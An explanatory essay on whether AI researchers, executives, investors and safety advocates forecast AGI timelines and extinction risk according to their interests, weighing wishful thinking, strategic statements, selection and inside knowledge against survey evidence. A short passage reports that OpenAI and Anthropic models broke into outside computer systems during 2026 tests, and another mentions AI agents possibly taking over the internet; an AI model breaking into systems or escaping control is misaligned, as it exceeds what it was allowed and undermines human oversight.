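# Do AI stakeholders forecast the outcomes they want? The evidence on preferences, employers and money

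## The question and the five possible explanations

Forecasts about advanced AI mostly concern when it will reach some stated level of ability and how dangerous it will be. Investors, governments and students choosing a career all act on them. Most published forecasts come from researchers in the field, according to *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, a page by AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers. These researchers are stakeholders, meaning that their income, status, funding or cause depends on how AI turns out or on what people expect of it. Investors in AI companies and campaigners who warn about AI are stakeholders too. The suspicion that stakeholders forecast what they want, or what they profit from saying, is hard to test.

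Suppose an engineer at an AI company owns shares in it and expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work, in three years. A professor of computer science owns no such shares and expects AGI in thirty. The obvious explanation is that the shares influenced the engineer's forecast. Long before the current AI boom, Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, found a similar pattern in a German and an Austrian technology Delphi, a survey that questions a panel of experts over several rounds. Among the experts who rated their own knowledge highest, those in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration. Tichy attributed the top experts' optimism to their involvement and to their tendency to underestimate how hard it is to get a technology built and adopted.

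Still, a gap of twenty-seven years does not show that anyone is biased. The engineer may have seen results that the professor has not. Or the engineer may have expected AGI soon as a student, taken the job for that reason, and received shares as part of the pay. The professor may have a stake too, such as a career spent on a rival approach to AI. The two may also be forecasting different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), points out that computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will first exist, and economists when it will change the economy. In one large survey, the median dates for two such milestones were 69 years apart. Nobody can settle the matter by checking who was right until AGI arrives.

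### Timelines and risk forecasts

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, usually given as the year by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance of it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) recounts that in 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said in 2024 that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and possibly much longer. The terms "early" and "late" are safer than "optimistic", which writers often use for early timelines, because a forecaster who expects AGI soon may also think it could kill everyone.

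A risk forecast, which people in the field call p(doom), is a stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) cites estimates ranging from effectively zero (LeCun) to 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). A person's timeline doesn't determine their risk forecast, because someone can expect AGI in three years and still think it will be safe.

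### Five links between a forecast and a stake

Desirability bias, or wishful thinking, means judging an outcome more likely because one wants it. The engineer with shares sincerely sees each new model as a sign that AGI is near. In other fields, experts' forecasts do correlate with their wishes. *Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) found in six Delphi studies that participants gave desirable futures higher probabilities than neutral ones, and undesirable futures lower probabilities. Further rounds of questioning reduced the difference but did not always remove it. In another Delphi study, *What will mobile and virtual work look like in the future?*, the correlation between a future's desirability and the probability experts gave it was 0.43.

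Wishful thinking would produce such a correlation, but so would other things. *Wishful Thinking about the Future* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2009) gives the example of an election. A voter may know things about a candidate that make them both like the candidate and expect a win, or they may come to like a candidate who seems likely to win. To rule this out, a researcher would have to control for what each person knows as well as how much, which Krizan and Windschitl consider very difficult.

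Krizan and Windschitl reserve the term for outcomes the forecaster cannot influence, because someone who can help bring about an outcome has good reason to think it more likely once they want it. One engineer has little effect on when AGI arrives, but the head of a large laboratory can direct billions of dollars at it, so that person's early timeline may partly describe what they plan to do.

A strategic statement is a public forecast that differs from the speaker's private belief because the difference benefits the speaker. For example, a founder might privately expect AGI in fifteen years but tell investors five. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* makes a similar claim, that shifting AGI timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition between companies. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, said that AGI was at least a decade away and that many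 companies were exaggerating what their AI agents could do (Fortune, 2025). But people can exaggerate sincerely, so proving that a forecast is strategic requires knowing the private forecast as well as the public one. Speakers can also benefit from predicting a late date. Krizan and Windschitl mention competitors who play down their chances to lull an opponent, and a company that fears regulation might say AGI is remote for a similar reason.

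Strategic speech and wishful thinking look alike from outside. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a blog post about OpenAI's promises on safety, compares the company to an oil firm that promises to act on climate change later. In the post's comparison, the firm may be lying, or it may be trying to be honest while its profits lead it to keep waiting for proof that never comes. For AI timelines, an anonymous survey could help distinguish the two, because a strategic speaker has less reason to distort an anonymous answer, while a wishful thinker would give the same date as in public.

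Selection is a difference between groups that arises because people with certain beliefs are more likely to join, stay, speak up or answer surveys. It doesn't require anyone's beliefs to change. For example, people who expect AGI in 2070 seldom apply to companies founded to build it. AI Impacts reasons that timelines depend partly on what people know about AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism, so the field attracts people who leaned towards early dates before they knew much about it. Selection causes error when people pool published forecasts, most of which come from the groups with the earliest dates, and treat the result as the view of informed people in general. AI Impacts concedes that expertise could produce the same gaps between groups.

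An information advantage is knowledge that some forecasters have and others lack. A researcher who has watched an unreleased model finish a week's work overnight has reason to expect AGI sooner than a professor who has used only public models. According to IT Brief UK, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared the mood inside the company to the early weeks of the pandemic, when some researchers saw a great change coming before the public did. That is an insider's own account, but Sarma and colleagues note that the most informative data on how far AI speeds up AI research, such as internal productivity figures, do belong to the labs. They add that the researchers who report on this speed-up have an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution. Private data cannot explain all of the disagreement, however, since Sarma and colleagues also observe that people with similar training, in the same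 organisation and looking at the same data, often disagree widely about both timelines and risk.

In a belief-driven preference, the causation runs the other way, and a person wants a policy or a pace because of what they already believe. In its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that many of its people considered the "safest quadrant" to be short timelines with a slow takeoff, the climb from the first AGI to much more powerful systems. Part of the reasoning was that if AGI came earlier, there would be less of a "compute overhang", a stock of spare computing power that could make the climb sudden. Someone persuaded by this argument wants AGI soon because they think soon is safer. Similarly, people in Field's survey who preferred AGI soon tended to see AI as a controllable tool. A critic could reply that a company that already wants to build AGI quickly has a motive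 to find the argument convincing.

How to interpret the engineer's forecast of three years depends on which explanation is right. Wishful thinking is a reason to expect a later date. If the engineer is speaking for effect, the date reveals little about what the engineer believes. Inside knowledge is a reason to move one's own date closer to the engineer's. Selection makes the number of colleagues who agree less informative, but it doesn't weaken the engineer's arguments. Several of these explanations probably apply to any real person, and a single forecast can't show how much each contributes.

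### Four kinds of stake

"Stake" is also a loose word. A person can want an outcome without having a financial interest in it. A patient may hope that AGI will cure a disease, and a parent may dread what it will do to the world their children live in. Such wishes can contribute to desirability bias, but they don't give anyone a reason to misreport the date they expect.

Earning money if AGI happens is different from earning money if other people expect it to happen. An employee whose shares will be valuable only once AGI exists has a strong reason to want it but gains little by talking about it. A founder raising money this year gains from the expectation even if AGI never comes, and so does a charity that asks donors to help prevent a catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues describe how optimistic forecasts bring in funding and talent. They also warn that people with stakes in AI companies may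 have an incentive to distort prices on prediction markets, where traders bet on future events, to influence what others believe about timelines. An employee who can sell shares today has both motives, because the share price depends on expectations now and would depend on AGI itself later.

Reputation is another possible explanation. Legg has had a forecast date on record since 2011, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, about the method behind current AI. Each would lose some standing if events clearly proved him wrong. A reputational stake pulls forecasters towards what they said before, whether they predicted an early date or a late one, and it can affect an academic with no shares as much as an executive with many. It doesn't always stop them from revising a forecast, though. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI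 2027*, moved his own date from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025.

### What wishful thinking alone would predict

If desirability bias alone shaped forecasts, each group's forecasts would lean towards what the group wants. The table uses an assumed typical wish for each group, which many individuals will not share.

| Group | Assumed wish | Timeline leans | Risk forecast leans |
|---|---|---|---|
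| Developers | AGI soon, and safe | Early | Low |
| Investors | AGI soon enough to profit from, and no catastrophe | Early | Low |
| Safety advocates who dread AGI | AGI late or never, and no catastrophe | Late | Low |
| Academic sceptics | To see their doubts about AGI borne out, and no catastrophe | Late | Low |

Every row has the same entry in the last column because hardly anyone wants a catastrophe. Wishful thinking about the outcome could make some people lower their risk forecasts more than others do, but it can't explain a forecast as high as 99%.

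Safety advocates are the most useful group to look at because desire and a funding motive would push their forecasts in opposite directions. An advocate who dreads AGI and forecasts by desire should give late dates and a low risk. A funding motive would lead the same person to give early dates and a high risk, because donors give more readily to stop a disaster that is both near and likely. For developers, early dates fit both motives, since a company that wants AGI soon also raises money more easily if investors expect it soon. Early dates and high risk from advocates would be evidence against desire as the main influence on their forecasts. They would not show that fundraising was the cause, because people who sincerely think that AGI is close and dangerous are the most likely to take up safety work.

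The prediction for advocates has experimental support, though it may seem odd if you assume that fear makes people expect the worst. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024), participants were worse at recognising patterns that could bring them a shock or a loss, and the effect was larger when the evidence was ambiguous. But dread may instead raise a risk forecast. Krizan and Windschitl also describe people who lower their hopes to brace for disappointment, and experiments in which having a stake in an outcome made people rate it as more likely, whether it was good or bad.

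General psychology gives only modest support for the idea that wanting an outcome raises the probability people state for it. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) pooled experiments that made an outcome desirable, mostly by attaching a small reward to it. In games of chance, desire roughly doubled the odds that people would predict the outcome when asked for a yes-or-no answer (an odds ratio of 2.26), but it had no effect on the probabilities they stated (a standardised difference of 0.01). For more realistic events, such as contests between teams, desire raised stated probabilities slightly (a standardised difference of 0.20), but that average comes from five experiments with very mixed results. Forecasts of AI timelines and risk belong with these realistic events, although nobody in the experiments had a fortune or a life's work at stake.

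## The view that forecasts follow interests

People who think that stakes shape AI forecasts mostly argue from motive, suspecting forecasters who gain when others believe them. They accuse company leaders of announcing early dates for AGI to raise money and recruit staff. They also accuse companies of exaggerating the risk of extinction to advertise the power of their products or to win regulations that keep out rivals. Critics accuse developers and investors of playing down the same risk because their income depends on AI, and safety organisations of exaggerating how near and dangerous AI is because they depend on donors who believe it.

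### Early dates as a way to raise money

In early 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei, his counterpart at Anthropic, said that AGI could arrive as early as 2026. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) pointed out that such predictions help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and energy. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, said that businesses had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". More than three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Exaggeration by executives would explain why they disagree with these researchers, but the disagreement would also arise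 if people who already expected AGI soon were more likely to join AI companies.

The most detailed version of this accusation is Jessica Taylor's 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*. Taylor, who had worked as an AI safety researcher, argued that social and political pressures distort estimates of when AI will arrive, mostly towards early dates.

Taylor first argues that the need for funding puts leaders under economic pressure to exaggerate the possibility of advanced AI arriving soon. Anyone who asks for a large sum must claim that the project is worth it, and an AI project is worth more if advanced AI is possible soon. Taylor's example is the Human Brain Project, which received €1.3 billion from the European Union. Its founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019, but by 2013, according to Taylor, many people already considered it a failure.

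Fear of rivals adds to the pressure. Taylor recalls the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when the US Air Force justified building more nuclear weapons by falsely claiming that the Soviet Union had more. Taylor compares this to the alarm in AI over Japan's Fifth Generation project, a $400 million government programme that began in 1982 and failed. Taylor had also heard people concerned about AI risk argue that others will build AGI soon and won't make it safe, so they must build it first and discuss their strategy in private. One reader objected that Taylor's source for the missile gap described failed intelligence and political manipulation, which is not quite the same as a lie.

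Taylor also discusses how the field treats its critics. After Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the methods of the time could not produce general intelligence, other AI researchers shunned him. When Gary Marcus criticised deep learning in 2018, Yann LeCun told him to stop making a career of criticism without proposing practical alternatives. Taylor reasons that if critics must offer their own route to AGI before anyone listens, every accepted criticism comes with another story about how AGI might arrive soon. LeCun fits this argument poorly, because he was telling audiences at the time that truly intelligent machines were very far away. In a later note, Taylor acknowledged that some of these critics were promoting late timelines, but maintained that their standards for criticism still protected early ones.

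The essay ends with a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, which Taylor took as a sign that many people had been deceived. Taylor admitted that the essay would have been substantially different, or not written at all, if the technical arguments for early AGI had seemed to have merit. The argument about incentives therefore depends on a technical judgement that Taylor left mostly to Marcus to defend.

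Scott Alexander, who now writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic about timelines, but most of the people he knew who expected AGI soon worked at nonprofits. His main objection was that Taylor could have written an equally compelling essay "proving" a bias towards late timelines, or towards either of the main American political parties. He appealed to Bayes' theorem, under which the effect of evidence on your confidence in a hypothesis depends on how likely you would be to see that evidence if the hypothesis were true, compared with if it were false. A writer could compile a list of incentives to forecast early dates whether or not those incentives noticeably affect forecasts, so the list should hardly change anyone's mind.

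Taylor replied that an equally compelling essay about the opposite bias would have required lying, and that courts still reach verdicts even though lawyers can argue for anything. That is reasonable, but a court hears both sides, and other readers soon argued that there was a bias towards later timelines. Researchers who had lived through the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after failed promises, feared that hype would damage the field's credibility again, so many of them treated late dates as the respectable view. Another reader pointed out that a researcher who says AGI is remote but practical AI will be profound gets most of the prestige and little of the responsibility. Taylor accepted that there was some pressure towards mainstream opinions, including later timelines. Nobody in the exchange had measured either pressure, though Alexander suggested surveying AI researchers about what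 they would feel uncomfortable saying.

They also disagreed about the word "scam". Alexander thought it unfair to call someone a liar for honestly reporting biased reasoning. Taylor answered that a pyramid scheme works the same way whether or not the person running it knows what it is. Taylor may be right that sincerity matters little to someone deciding whether to trust a forecast date, but sincere bias is harder to test for than lying.

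To show that fundraising shapes a company's AGI date, a critic would need an executive's private estimate to compare with the public one, or a record of dates moving closer when the company needed money. Revenue projections given to investors are a partial check. Reports in 2025 said that OpenAI projected revenue of $100–120 billion for 2029 and Anthropic projected $34.5 billion for 2027. Microsoft already had revenue of about $250 billion a year without AGI, so critics inferred that the companies didn't believe their own timelines. A defender suggested that OpenAI expected investors to disbelieve anything higher, but if investors are that sceptical, early AGI dates are a poor way to raise money from them.

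Some critics also find it suspicious that Amodei's predicted dates seem to move later. In 2023 he said that a model that could pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation might be two or three years away. In 2025 he expected a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027. The second prediction describes a much more capable system, so it isn't clear that he moved the date.

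### Danger as advertising and as a barrier to rivals

In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The following month the investor Marc Andreessen offered an economic explanation for such warnings in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen 2023), an essay on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z. He borrowed the terms "Baptists" and "bootleggers" from the history of Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was destroying society, while bootleggers got rich by selling it illegally. According to Andreessen, the Baptists in AI sincerely believe that the technology could kill everyone, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI companies and protected them from start-ups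 and from open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and gives the example of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act. It was meant to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but the same banks grew much larger after it passed.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, made a similar accusation in October 2023. According to Business Insider, he said that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source and were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He thought this fear could lead to a licensing system that would crush innovation. In a post of 29 October, which DailyAI reproduced, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulators to serve its interests. He also told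 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that they were giving the lobbyists ammunition, which would make the two scientists Baptists in Andreessen's sense.

In a later letter in The Batch, *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Ng wrote that some entrepreneurs attract investors by suggesting that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. He also described a process that involves no deceit, in which someone makes a mild statement about danger, receives attention and praise, makes a stronger one, and then feels obliged to stay consistent. This process would produce forecasts of high risk that the forecasters sincerely believe, and it could affect an unpaid campaigner as well as a chief executive.

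More recently the main accuser has been Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI. In September 2026 he told CBS that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030 and that the people who warn of it "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Huang suggested that companies want relief from existing laws rather than new ones, almost the reverse of what Ng and LeCun had accused them of. He supported this only by inviting people to "read between the lines", and he said that he did not know their motives. Andreessen, too, wrote that impugning motives was not enough and that the arguments had to be answered on their merits. Ng conceded in his letter that any particular person's motives are hard to guess.

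None of the accusers produced an internal document describing the plan, which would settle the matter. Lobbying is easier to observe, and it doesn't fit the accusation neatly. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. In 2025 Altman told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025). A company that wanted a licensing system to shut out its rivals would be unlikely to say that.

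Amodei's proposals fit this view better. In July 2026 he called for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on chips and on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026) says these controls target practices that help China develop powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such models compete with Anthropic's. Yet someone who sincerely feared the spread of dangerous AI would propose much the same measures, and mandatory tests would apply to Anthropic too. When Huang made an earlier version of his accusation, Anthropic answered that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build AI safely and that he wanted a transparency standard covering his own company (Fortune, 2025). Amodei told CBS News that his concerns were genuine and that people could already check some of his claims.

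### Reassurance from people who profit

Critics of the industry make the opposite accusation. After Andreessen's essay appeared, Disconnect, a technology blog, pointed out that his firm had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency before it turned to AI. The firm, which has a clear stake in light regulation, later helped found Leading the Future, a network of political committees that supports pro-AI candidates, and gave it $50 million, according to Common Dreams. The donations show how much regulation matters to the firm, but not that Andreessen privately believes AI is more dangerous than he says.

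Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* offers something closer to evidence of motive. In 2014 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, now Meta, invited Elon Musk to meet him and several Facebook researchers, including LeCun, hoping Musk would stop talking so much about the dangers of AI. Metz writes that Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think companies like his would harm the world with AI. So a business interest affected what Zuckerberg wanted people to hear. He may still have believed his own reassurances, since an executive who thinks a danger is imaginary has just as much reason to want others to stop discussing it.

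Evidence for the accusation would be a person who expresses more worry in private than in public, or whose worry grows after selling their shares. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, comes close to the first. Several people have reported that in private he accepts that AI could replace humanity and dismisses efforts to prevent it as "speciesist". But if the reports are right, Page doesn't mind that outcome, so he is a poor example of someone hiding a fear to protect his income.

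### Which executives warn of extinction

The companies that sell the most AI should encourage talk of extinction if it helps sell AI and discourage it if it threatens their income. We wouldn't expect the same company to do both, at least in front of the same audience. The table compares what leading executives have said.

| Executive | Company | Statement on extinction or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
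| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | Told *WIRED* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI showing up |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | In 2016, called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid |
| Jeff Bezos | Amazon | In 2018, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" |
| Tim Cook | Apple | In 2023, answered a question about extinction by calling for regulation |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | In 2023, said he had never worried about the technology; in 2026, gave a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030 |
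| Sundar Pichai | Google | In 2023, said that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology |
| Elon Musk | xAI | In 2014, called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | Signed the 2023 statement on extinction |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | Signed the 2023 statement on extinction |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Signed the 2023 statement; in 2025, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" |

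Most heads of the largest technology companies dismissed the danger or avoided the question, while the heads of specialised AI labs warned of it. Pichai is hard to classify because the television narrator presented his remark as about disinformation. At Microsoft, the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 statement, but his boss, Nadella, did not.

This weakens the idea that the technology industry as a whole spreads fear to make money. In the two years after ChatGPT appeared, Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion while its chief executive played down the danger, comparing the technology to a microwave oven. The labs could still have a financial motive to spread fear, however. A young company with little revenue needs attention more than Microsoft does, and a licensing system would help a lab that keeps its models closed and hurt one that gives them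 away.

That suggests a more careful version of the accusation, in which each executive describes the danger in whatever way suits their business. The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023) already described companies on both sides lobbying for rules that favoured them. The positions executives took in 2026 fit this version fairly well. Huang, who sells chips to everyone, organised a letter in support of open models. Zuckerberg argued that putting "personal superintelligence" in everyone's hands would protect against control by a few companies and governments. Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body to test models before release. Martindale's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (2026) found the same division in September, when Western developers of the most advanced models favoured outside governance and supporters of open-weight models were much less keen.

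But it's easy to find a business reason for a position once you know what the position is. If Amodei had said AI was safe, critics could have said he was reassuring customers. OpenAI sells closed models but supports investment in open ones, so anyone predicting its policy from its business model alone would have got part of it wrong. Beliefs may also have shaped business interests, since people who feared AI would be dangerous may have chosen to start labs that keep their models closed.

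Statements people made before they had a company to promote are more informative. Musk called AI an existential threat about nine years before he founded xAI. In February 2015, most of a year before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Neither was advertising a product at the time, although Altman may already have been thinking about one. An employee at one of the leading labs, who had discussed the subject privately with nearly everyone relevant there, told a journalist that the leaders' concern was usually genuine.

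Altman's later statements give some support to the accusation that money makes people play down risk. He became more cheerful as OpenAI grew. In November 2023 he said that he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and in a 2024 essay about the future the only downside he named was disruption to the labour market. But his opinion may have changed because the models of those years were fairly well behaved. In July 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. By September Altman agreed with Amodei on the "need to pace the frontier", according to the Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* (2026). His profits hadn't disappeared, so income alone can't explain why he started warning again. The break-ins could have changed his mind or made reassurance look foolish.

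Amodei has been more consistent. In January 2026 he wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023 (The Irish Times, 2026). In September, according to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026), he said the industry should slow down and that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year. A slowdown would cost Anthropic revenue, but much less if its competitors had to slow down as well.

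Andreessen's advice for such cases was to watch what people do rather than what they say, and the companies' actions are mixed evidence. RTHK (2026) reported that in February Anthropic removed its safety charter's pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would otherwise dominate. OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August, then resumed under tighter controls. Two weeks is a real delay in a race between labs, but not a long one. In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs signed a petition asking Washington to build the means to slow AI development if it begins to escape human control. People whose pay depends on rapid progress should be reluctant to ask for that, though they lose nothing by signing unless the government acts. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that an Anthropic researcher gave up more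 in September, resigning to warn that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Someone who wanted to advertise Anthropic's products, or to protect an income from them, would probably have stayed.

### Safety organisations and their donors

Andreessen also accused people outside the companies, writing that AI safety experts and risk researchers are "paid to be doomers" and that anyone who receives a salary or grant to spread panic about AI is probably a bootlegger. A reader of Taylor's essay had made the point more mildly in 2019, arguing that think tanks and universities sell advice, so they benefit when a new technology seems to bring great risks that only experts can navigate.

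The motive is plausible, but Andreessen's evidence for it is thin. He linked to universities, think tanks and other groups. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, followed one link and found a project by researchers who already worked at Stanford and had reported many benefits of AI along with some concerns. That isn't an example of paying someone to attack AI. A grant to study a danger also doesn't show that the recipient would have believed in the danger less without the money.

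Marcus makes a different complaint in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He argues that safety advocates accepted the companies' hype about early AGI too uncritically, and that their warnings sped up the development they wanted to slow. If so, forecasts of early AGI have hurt the advocates' cause, even if they helped fundraising. But he is describing credulity, which doesn't require a financial motive.

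A recent career move shows why the accusation is hard to test. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026 he said that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). A cynic could say that he warns of the danger because his new job depends on it being real, but it is at least as likely that he took the job because he had become more worried.

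Donors also choose whom to fund, and someone who expects AGI soon will tend to fund organisations that agree. Funding would therefore correlate with early AGI forecasts even if no employee ever changed a forecast to please a donor. To show that the money had an effect, a critic would have to follow the same people over time and find that, after receiving grants, they moved their AGI dates earlier or raised their risk forecasts by more than similar researchers without grants did.

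## The view that job choice and inside knowledge explain the differences

The staff of an AI company could expect AGI to arrive decades earlier than everyone else expects without being dishonest or wishful. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, and once they work at a lab they see results that outsiders don't. Someone who defends the labs' forecasts on these grounds can accept that predicting early dates is profitable and still deny that the profit changed anyone's mind.

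### Who joins the field

AI Impacts argues that optimists are more likely to enter AI, and that AI researchers who think human-level AI is feasible soon are then more likely to specialise in AGI. AGI researchers would therefore give early dates on average, even if each weighed the evidence fairly. People working in AI also made most of the public predictions. Of 41 statements since 2000, 13 came from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers. The argument applies only to forecasts that rest on personal judgement rather than on a procedure others can check, but AI Impacts thought most AI forecasts depended heavily on judgement.

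The statements came from a collection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the median date for human-level AI as 2033 among AGI researchers, 2051 among other AI researchers, 2031 among futurists and 2101 among everyone else. *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) reports that about 85% of the AGI researchers gave earlier dates than the median AI researcher. The futurist and "everyone else" groups had only twelve people combined, and a colleague of Grace's had sorted people into groups quickly, partly by searching for them on Google.

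These gaps were about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more between AI researchers and the rest. AI Impacts treated them as the most that selection could account for, and concluded that published predictions were probably too early "by roughly decades". That conclusion holds only if selection accounts for most of the gap, which an upper limit doesn't show. Grace suggested that AGI researchers may also give earlier dates because they know more, or because they commit the planning fallacy by underestimating how long their own projects will take.

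Grace tried to tell the explanations apart by comparing how the two groups' forecast dates were spread. If the planning fallacy explained the difference, the AGI researchers' dates might look like the other researchers' dates with every waiting time cut by the same fraction. If selection explained it, they would look like the early end of the other researchers' dates. If expertise explained it, they might fall within a narrower range. These patterns look much alike on a graph, and all of them roughly fitted the data.

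Older surveys allow a similar comparison between people who attended different conferences. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and how likely such machines would be to lead to an existential catastrophe if someone built them.

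| Group | Respondents | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of two AGI conferences in Oxford | 72 | 2040 | 24% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2048 | 18% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 2050 | 8% |

The AGI group gave the earliest date and the highest probability of catastrophe. Selection explains that combination more easily than wishful thinking does, since one of the two conferences was about the impacts and risks of AGI, and people who think AGI is both near and dangerous have the most reason to attend. The gap in dates between the AGI group and the most-cited authors was ten years, about half the gap in the MIRI collection.

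Other surveys fit the argument less well. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list since extended by its editors, includes a survey of attendees at a 2011 Oxford conference on machine intelligence. They overlapped with the AGI crowd, but their median was 2050, no earlier than the most-cited authors' median. In a 2017 survey by Walsh, also on the list, 548 non-experts gave a median of 2039 and 200 AI experts gave 2061. If optimists become AI researchers, the experts should have given the earlier date. Non-experts who answer a survey about AI may be unusually enthusiastic about it, but 548 of them are harder to dismiss than the handful of outsiders in the MIRI collection.

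The field has changed since Müller and Bostrom ran their survey. AGI was then a fringe subject, and researchers who took it up risked looking like cranks, so those who did probably believed in it firmly. Today the companies pursuing AGI are among the best-known employers in technology, and someone may join one for the salary without any strong view about dates, so job choice may reveal less about a recruit's beliefs than it did. More recent surveys also cover many more people. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers' median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2026 the experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey, gave a median of 2050 for AGI, according to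 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. A gap between two small groups in 2015 is not a good reason to add two decades to either date.

### Which predictions get published

Selection can also happen after people have formed their views. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* argues that someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and that publishers find the nearer date more interesting. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it and those who expect it later won't, so anyone collecting predictions from the books will record only the earlier dates.

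People who collect predictions can make this worse. The futurist Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in conversation. The MIRI collection includes Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but leaves out Kapor's.

To estimate the size of the effect, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar groups, because surveys also include people who would never have volunteered a date. The survey dates were up to two decades later. AI Impacts inferred that the effect makes the median public prediction less than a decade too early, but it described the comparison as rough, and the comparison controlled for almost nothing else. The effect doesn't depend on having a stake in AI, so a retired professor with a surprising idea for a book is as likely to contribute to it as a company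 founder.

### Shane Legg's forecast before DeepMind

For a single person, it is sometimes possible to check whether the forecast or the stake came first. Shane Legg's forecast of AGI by 2028 is older than the 2011 statement usually cited. At the end of 2009, Legg wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009) that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. His most likely year was still 2025, but his average was 2028, because he saw a fair chance that AGI would take until the 2030s. He was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Al Fin (2009) repeated these figures that December in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, so Legg didn't backdate them.

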